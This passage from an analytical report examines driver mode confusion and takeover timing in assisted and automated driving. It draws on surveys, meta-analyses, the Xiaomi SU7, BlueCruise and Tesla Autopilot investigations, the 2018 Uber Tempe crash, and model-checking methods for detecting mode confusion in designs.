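Two surveys from Delft University of Technology measure this gap. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don’t know if I use it*, reanalysed 838 drivers' answers to Kim's 2024 survey. Just over 6% did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control, compared with 3.7% for lane keeping and 2.6% for a warning when the car drifts out of its lane. Uncertainty was more common among people who drove less than 5,000 kilometres a year, did not own a car or were under 30. These small percentages do not include drivers who were sure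 of their answer but wrong.

*Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked drivers' answers about their cars against a catalogue of standard equipment. The survey covered 1,487 American owners of cars from the 2021 model year or later, all of which should have had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Yet 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. Owners were slightly more confident about lane keeping, even though they were more often wrong about it. About 61% of owners of 2021 cars gave the right answer on lane keeping, compared with more than 90% of owners of 2025 cars.

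The respondents came from an online panel and were younger than typical owners of newer cars, so the percentages may not hold for all drivers. The catalogue could also be wrong about a particular car. A larger limitation is that every car on the list had both systems, so the survey could not detect drivers who believed their car had a system it lacked. That mistake would be more dangerous on the road.

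This also makes the owners' reasons harder to interpret. Those who were confident and right most often said that they had used the system, and they mentioned a dealer's explanation more often than those who were confident and wrong. But the right answer was always "yes", and few people who wrongly answered "no" would say it was because they had used the system. The replies of owners who were wrong and unsure are more useful. These owners were more likely than unsure owners who were right to say that they had never tried the system or had no information about it.

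## Takeovers that come too late

A driver can know which mode the car is in and what that mode requires, and still take over too late to prevent a crash. Taking over involves several steps, and the car keeps moving while the driver completes them.

### The steps of a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe a takeover as a sequence that runs from perceiving a signal to moving the controls. With the car's recovery added, the steps are:

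1. Notice. The driver hears a chime, feels a vibration or sees the hazard.
2. Look. The driver's eyes move from the phone or film to the road.
3. Understand. The driver works out what is wrong and whether to brake, steer or do both.
4. Act. The driver's hands and feet return to the controls, and the driver brakes or steers.
5. Recover the vehicle. The car slows or changes course until the danger has passed.

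The second step can include a look at the instruments. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a takeover request drew drivers' eyes to the instruments, which briefly took up 40% of their gaze.

The steps also overlap, and a driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver knows why. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites experiments in which the time drivers took to get ready at the controls hardly varied with the situation, which suggests a reflex. The paper therefore measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. This excludes the fifth step, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still crash.

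### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car at 116 km/h travels 88 metres in that time. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time available, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. The overall average therefore reflects both how fast drivers can act and how fast they think they need to.

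Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what slows drivers down:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby, compared with none | 0.49 s slower |
| A request the driver could anticipate, compared with one they could not | 0.54 s faster |
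| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

Only the results for handheld devices and second takeovers rest on more than five studies each.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 papers, including that meta-analysis, and argue that averages are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Some drivers need much longer than average to take over, and a car that allows only the average time gives them too little. But if the car warns everyone very early, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

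Liang and colleagues' review also includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. These averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues treat this as a difference between real cars and simulators, but it may have more to do with who was driving, since people who drive for manufacturers are presumably watching the road.

### What the experiments leave out

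Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator know that nothing can hurt them, which may make them slower to take over, but they usually know that a takeover is coming, which makes them faster. In a typical experiment, described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator did a memory task while the car drove at 100 km/h. The request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, when the car was seven seconds from a collision site. A driver on a real motorway may have gone an hour without needing to touch anything before such a request.

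The averages also leave out the slowest people, those who did not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues could not examine the effects of tiredness or alcohol. They caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

Newer data from real roads help with the missing fifth step. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers from cars with Level 2 systems. They left out takeovers for turns, lane changes and traffic lights. The drivers had all recorded their journeys with openpilot, a driver-assistance package that can either control the car or log what its factory system does.

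In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Danger typically passed about 2.1 seconds after the switch-off, but in about a quarter of cases it had not passed after five. A driver who intervenes because a gap is closing will naturally see it close a little further. Even so, drivers need more warning to avoid a crash than the time it takes to touch the brake.

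### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, killing three university students (Gizmochina, 2025). The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway.

Xiaomi published data from the car three days later. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”* gives the same order of events for the last seconds:

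| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver has assisted driving on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver has the brake pedal 38% of the way down |
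| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier |

The last speed the car recorded before the impact was about 97 km/h. The driver acted about a second after the warning, faster than the average in almost every experiment, so slow reactions do not explain the crash. The distance might. A car that travels at speed *v* while its driver reacts for a time *t*, and then brakes at a rate *a*, needs this much road to stop:

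distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 116 km/h, or 32.2 metres per second, full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 65 metres. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds brings the stopping distance to about 113 metres. According to the log, the impact came two to four seconds after the warning, so the barrier was at most 64 to 129 metres away when the warning came.

If the true figure was two seconds, the car would have hit the barrier even with instant full braking. With four seconds, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked fully could have stopped about 16 metres short of the barrier. TechNode cites US government research in which drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert. A driver with that response time would have needed 139 metres to stop and would have hit the barrier even with four seconds.

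These figures are overestimates, because the car was slowing and covered less ground than it would have at a constant 116 km/h. If it slowed evenly, the barrier was between 59 and 118 metres away. The car still had about 70% of its kinetic energy when it hit. The pedal readings suggest that the driver could have braked harder, but they were also steering, at night, towards a gap that had not been there before the roadworks.

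The car's emergency braking did not help either. According to TechNode, Xiaomi said the system could brake for stationary vehicles but did not respond to barriers or traffic cones. The driver therefore had to stop the car, and even prompt full braking could have done so in time only if the warning came towards the upper end of the two-to-four-second range. The driver would have had more room to stop if the warning had come earlier or if they had already seen the closed lane.

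The log doesn't show whether the driver was confused about the mode. The earlier alerts for distraction and a loose grip on the wheel could mean that the driver was relying too much on the system, or that the driver thought the car would handle roadworks. All driver-assistance systems on sale in China at the time were Level 2 or lower, so the driver was responsible for watching the road throughout.

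### What the authorities did

Officials have confirmed much less than Xiaomi has published. Global Times reported that Tongling's traffic authority had opened an investigation into the cause, and Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported that the city had set up a special team. Neither report contains an official finding. The timings above come from Xiaomi, which has an interest in showing that the driver was in control.

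Regulators acted before there was a finding. In April 2025 China's industry ministry told car makers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. According to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), the crash led regulators to finalise stricter safety rules. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems that would require cars to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and are watching the road.

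Such checks could shorten the first two steps of a takeover, since a driver who is already looking does not have to be alerted. They would not solve the problem of a car detecting a barrier only 100 metres away. Chinese guidelines from 2024 had already suggested allowing at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control, which is 322 metres at 116 km/h. But that allowance suits Level 3, where the driver may look away, whereas a Level 2 driver is not guaranteed any notice.

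In October 2026 the ministry was consulting on a rule that would require a Level 3 car to light a blue-green lamp automatically while its system is driving, according to 中华网's *一盏智驾小蓝灯明确“谁在承担后果” 智能驾驶权责划分新标准* (2026), a commentary in favour of the rule. The lamp would let police and other drivers see that the system was driving. The SU7 would not have shown this light, because it had no Level 3 system.

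### Two BlueCruise crashes with no takeover

The Xiaomi driver at least had a warning. In early 2024 two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise in its hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles without braking or steering at all, and their cars did not brake for them. The NTSB investigated both crashes, which happened at night and involved 2022 Mustang Mach-Es:

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
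|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda in the centre lane | A Hyundai, which it pushed into a Toyota |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the two stationary cars |

In both cases another car had just swerved to avoid the obstacle, so other drivers could see it in time.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The software treated a vehicle as stationary if the sensors had never registered it as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake suddenly and unnecessarily on a motorway. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

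Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it needed the camera and radar together to reach a confidence of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the sensors first registered the Hyundai as stationary 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to brake in such conditions.

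The driver therefore had to notice the obstacle unaided. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the five-second timer in the system that monitored the driver's attention. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver mostly looked at the centre screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. The driver glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, while the car travelled about 167 metres. The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert during that time.

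In Philadelphia the system classified the driver as watching the road for the whole five seconds, but the camera image showed the driver holding a dark object above the steering wheel. The NTSB thought the driver was probably using a phone, which the system could not distinguish from the road behind it.

### Over-reliance or mode confusion?

The NTSB found that the San Antonio crash was probably caused by the driver's distraction, likely by the navigation display, which stemmed from over-reliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit and may have stopped there because of it. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the Ford driver's alcohol impairment, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction stemming from over-reliance on the automation and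 misuse of it. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to connect its speed-limiting system properly to BlueCruise.

The evidence for San Antonio supports the NTSB's emphasis on over-reliance. The driver correctly told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times the driver did so within two seconds, as a driver keeping track of the mode would. Eight seconds before the crash, the car also reminded the driver to look at the road, a duty the driver then neglected.

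Neither driver gave the NTSB an account that settles what they expected the car to do. A driver who believed BlueCruise would brake for a stopped car at 75 mph misunderstood the mode, as McGee misunderstood Autopilot at Key Largo, and Ford's manual would not have corrected that belief. But a driver who knows that Level 2 requires watching the road can avoid the crash without knowing the 65 mph rule, and there is no sign that either driver thought they were allowed to stop watching. A clearer mode display would probably have made no difference. The NTSB instead asked Ford to detect repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on.

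### Autopilot's last second

In June 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. At 70 mph a car travels 31 metres in a second, less than half the distance it needs to stop.

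The average cannot show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame, though the finding encouraged that suspicion. A system may also switch off because the driver has braked or because it has encountered something it cannot handle, and the timing looks much the same. The same report gave a better reason to worry about drivers' attention. Where there was video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds, about three times the average takeover time in the experiments.

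NHTSA continued the investigation, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to install software with stronger attention warnings. When the regulator closed the case in April 2024, it sorted 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

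Those 111 crashes are the clearest sign of mode confusion in the investigation, because a driver who switches off the steering by accident is likely to think it is still on. They fit the IIHS survey, in which most Tesla owners wrongly expected the steering to stay on after they nudged the wheel. NHTSA opened a second inquiry the same month into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed.

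### Was the driver in control at impact?

A log can correctly record manual driving at the moment of a crash and still mislead readers about who was in control while the crash was avoidable. The SU7 needed about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, so the last chance to stop by braking alone came about two seconds before the impact. The driver took over between one and three seconds before the impact. Because the timestamps are in whole seconds, they don't show whether stopping was already impossible when the driver took over, or whether the driver still had up to a second in which full braking would have worked.

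During those seconds the driver had authority, since the car obeyed the wheel and the brake, but may no longer have been able to prevent the crash. Calling the crash manual takes only the driver's authority into account. This classification makes little difference to responsibility at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road whether the system is on or off. It matters more for judging whether the system is safe, because a crash that began under automation is left out of the system's crash count.

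Regulators can avoid this by counting over a longer period. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla's safety statistics use five seconds. Either rule would include a crash like the SU7's. A long window can overcount by including crashes in which the driver deliberately switched off the system 20 seconds earlier and then made an unrelated mistake, but investigators can remove such cases afterwards if they have the data.

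The switch-off time alone also doesn't reliably show who acted first. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, and in 65.6% of them the driver did so before the logged switch-off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, too short to matter in most crashes. But it means that the log can show automation in control when the driver is already braking, and that the switch-off is often a result of the takeover. A useful record would include separate times for the warning, the driver's first input and the switch-off, along with the cause of the switch-off.

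Many cars do not keep such a record. The Ford data that showed mode changes before the two BlueCruise crashes did not distinguish changes made by the driver from those made by the system. In San Antonio, the module meant to store sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum. NTSB (2026) notes that no federal rule requires these systems to record crash data, and the agency has asked NHTSA to introduce one that covers driver alerts, system faults and whether the automation was on.

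## The Uber test vehicle crash of 2018

A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The operator in the driver's seat turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the software off, so the car was formally under manual control when it hit her. At 39 mph, the car travelled about 35 centimetres between the operator's turn of the wheel and the impact.

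According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with sensors, computers and its own driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a route Uber had mapped in advance.

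The software was meant to reach Level 4. Because it was unfinished, Uber paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over when necessary. Vasquez therefore had the duties of a Level 2 driver, although the car did almost everything a Level 4 car does.

### From first detection to impact

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and the final report give the same sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Software's response |
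|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
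| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed from about 45 mph to 39 mph over this period, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

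The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of that class of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It had several seconds of position data, though two positions a moment apart are enough to estimate a walker's speed and direction. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would move up the left lane beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the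 right, the direction she was walking.

Uber's software did not include crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to people it detected. It could predict such a crossing only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. It relied on them to handle a common hazard that its software could not reliably predict.

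### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression and used it because it feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

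If the operator had not acted by the end of that second, the software braked if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact, and the NTSB found that this rule made testing on public roads more dangerous.

The preliminary report of May 2018 stated that the system was "not designed to alert the operator", as Fortune (2018) reported. The final report established that there was an alert, but that it came only after the pause. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Vasquez had already looked up about a second before impact.

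An immediate alert would probably have come too late as well. Earlier in the trip, the software had warned Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That was a routine handover, so she might have reacted faster to an urgent alarm, but she was unlikely to do so in much less than a second.

The one-second pause also mattered less than it seems. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. Braking at once at the limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But braking could build up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. Within both limits, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Instant full braking, which police measured at 0.92 g on that road, would just have stopped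 the car in time.

These figures are calculated as if Herzberg were standing still. She was walking out of the car's path, so delaying the car slightly might have let her get clear. Even so, the software recognised the danger too late for braking within its own limits to help much.

### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically when Uber's software took control.

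Early coverage, including Fortune's, attributed Uber's decision to disable Volvo's automatic braking to a wish to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Volvo and Uber gave investigators two more specific reasons. Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake. Disabling Volvo's system left a single controller, but Uber's software did not brake as readily as the system it replaced.

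Volvo then simulated the crash with its systems switched on, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, and the car was doing 43.8 mph shortly before the braking would have started. However, independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, support the result. Thatcham recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same Volvo model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

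### The operator

Uber required Vasquez to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, an inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

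Vasquez looked down again six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no input in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone.

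She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and in the car's video Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague, who was standing in for Herzberg, from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have seen Herzberg later.

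The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The two-second figure is counted from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. An operator who took 2.72 seconds from that point, the average in Zhang and colleagues' review of takeover experiments, would have braked too late to stop fully. An operator watching the road with a foot over the brake should be quicker than experiment participants who had been given another task. The margin was still narrow enough that the absence of a second operator in the passenger seat mattered.

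### The second crew member

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat behind the wheel, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, and used the freed staff to run more cars. Vasquez had begun training as the note-taker and switched to operating alone that October.

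The second person had no brake pedal and was not there mainly to watch the road, so it is uncertain whether they would have seen Herzberg in time. If they had, they could have shouted. Their presence would probably also have made it harder for the operator to stream a television programme at the wheel. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator who rode alone had no colleague in the car to report them.

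### Why nobody braked

| Party | Why it did not brake | What Uber's arrangement assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | It recognised the emergency late, paused, and then ruled out hard braking | An attentive operator would handle emergencies |
| Volvo's emergency braking | It switched off when Uber's software took control | Uber's software and the operator would replace it |
| Operator | She was looking down | She would watch continuously, although the car rarely needed her |
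| Second crew member | Uber had removed the post | One person with a tablet could do both jobs |

Uber's rules made the operator responsible for intervening, but in practice neither she nor the software took charge of the decision to brake. Uber had built the software to leave the hardest cases to her without alerting her when one arose, while she relied on the software to handle the road. The operator and the software were each other's backup, and Uber had removed two other safeguards that might have compensated if both failed.

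Vasquez was not confused about the mode in the strict sense. She had switched the software back on herself 19 minutes before the crash, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the software as a factor. Knowing the mode did not help, because the arrangement depended on her acting on that knowledge continuously.

### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators poorly, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of testing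 as contributing factors.

Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage unless somebody had reported an infraction. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber also had no safety division, and its head of operations served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had made these changes:

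- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block.
- Uber removed action suppression, let the software brake hard even if only to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which braking command would take priority in which circumstances.
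- Two people rode in each car again, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the pause, but at 25 mph a car has far less need to brake hard on uncertain evidence. The changes to the Volvo system are more telling, because Uber resolved both technical objections to leaving it on within nine months of the crash.

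### The prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, KQED reported. The prosecutor was from neighbouring Yavapai County, which had taken the case because of a possible conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened (Fortune, 2019).

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was a felony that a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was bound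 to happen eventually.

### Moral crumple zone or neglected duty?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish first posted the paper in 2016, before the Tempe crash.

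The opposing view is that Vasquez neglected a plain duty. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

That understates the job, since Uber had also given her the note-taking that a second person used to do, and using the tablet meant looking away. But the extra work made no difference on this trip, because she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. She could have braked or steered at any moment, and an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In that respect, her control was not limited in the way Elish's idea requires.

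Her ability to keep watching is harder to judge. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and do worse the more reliable it is. Vasquez had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. Visual Expert, a website that analyses accidents, argues that the agency contradicted its own analysis by blaming her. The *Arizona State Law Journal* article asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded at once, but it classes the car as Level 3, which lets drivers look away, and Uber never gave her that permission.

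The criticism of Vasquez's conviction would be stronger if she had merely lost focus while watching an empty road. The video stream began a few minutes before the car reached public roads, and Uber's policy banned phones at the wheel. Complacency may explain why she thought streaming was safe, but her choice was still avoidable, so the conviction does not seem to misplace the blame.

Elish's idea fits the treatment of Uber better. Herzberg might have lived if the operator had been watching, if the software had kept track of a walking person, if Volvo's braking had been left on, or perhaps if a second person had been in the car. Uber controlled the last three and also decided how closely to supervise the operator. Yet Vasquez was the only party convicted of a crime. The NTSB spread responsibility more widely in its list of contributing factors, but it too named the operator's inattention as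 the probable cause and treated Uber's decisions as secondary.

Uber also had reason to doubt that its operators would carry out the duty it had assigned them. In the eleven months to February 2018, its infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, but continued to rely on a single operator in each car.

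## Finding mode confusion in a design before it is built

People discovered nearly all the confusions described so far through use, in accidents, simulators or road trials. But the rules for how a system changes mode are usually written before anyone flies or drives it, so an engineer can search them for sequences of events that would mislead a person about the mode even if that person had followed the manual.

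### Running two state machines side by side

The search for mode confusion needs two state machines, one describing the actual system and the other describing the system as its user understands it. A state machine is a list of states with a rule for each event that gives the next state.

In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) suggest taking the user's model of the system from training material, since manuals exist partly to give people a workable picture of the system, or from a plain requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle". Andre and Degani work from what the user can see. In their analysis, the user must be able to track the machine's state from the display alone, without remembering earlier button presses.

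The user's version is normally simpler, so the engineer also writes down which machine states count as which user state. The search then goes like this:

1. Put both machines in their starting states. This is the first pair.
2. Take a pair and apply to both halves every event that could happen there, such as a button press or the end of a mapped road.
3. Record each new pair that results. If its two halves don't correspond, report it along with the events that led to it.
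4. Repeat until no unexamined pairs are left.

If the machine has m states and the user's model has n, there are at most m × n pairs of states to check, so the search always ends. Engineers call a program that runs this search a model checker. It covers every possible sequence, while a test pilot in a simulator can try only a small fraction of them, but it replaces the pilot with a much cruder model.

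Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann distinguish three kinds of bad pair:

- In an error state, the person believes the machine is in one mode and it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the person is right about the current mode, but the machine can make a change that the person's model leaves out. A BlueCruise driver who doesn't know that passing 80 mph ends hands-free mode is in a blocking state.
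- In an augmenting state, the person is right about the current mode but expects a change that the machine will not make. The Gothenburg drivers who kept pressing the Level 3 button where the car did not offer Level 3 were in augmenting states.

To catch blocking and augmenting states, the search has to compare both the modes in each pair and the next steps available from each half.

### A worked example: what follows Level 3

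Suppose a car has three modes: manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. One button switches between manual driving and Level 2. When the car offers Level 3, the driver can accept it from either of the other modes. Braking always leads to manual driving. When Level 3 reaches the end of its permitted stretch of road and the driver takes over, the car also goes to manual. The driver's model matches the car's rules except at this last step, where the driver expects Level 2, as two of the drivers in Gothenburg did.

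Each pair below gives the car's mode first and the driver's belief second. The search starts in the top row and adds a row whenever it reaches a new pair.

| Pair | Level 2 button | Accept Level 3 | Level 3 ends | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, manual | L2, L2 | L3, L3 | – | Manual, manual |
| L2, L2 | Manual, manual | L3, L3 | – | Manual, manual |
| L3, L3 | No change | No change | Manual, L2 | Manual, manual |
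| Manual, L2 | L2, manual | L3, L3 | – | Manual, manual |
| L2, manual | Manual, L2 | L3, L3 | – | Manual, manual |

Nine pairs are possible, and the search reaches five, two of which are error states. The shortest path to an error state has two events. The driver accepts Level 3 and then rides until it ends, which leaves the car in manual while the driver waits for it to steer.

The last two rows are easy to miss without doing the search. A driver who wrongly believes Level 2 is on may press its button to switch it off and drive by hand. The press switches Level 2 on, so the driver now believes they are steering alone while the car steers too. Pressing again restores the original error. Unless the driver looks at the display, only braking or another stretch of Level 3 will make their belief match the car's actual mode again.

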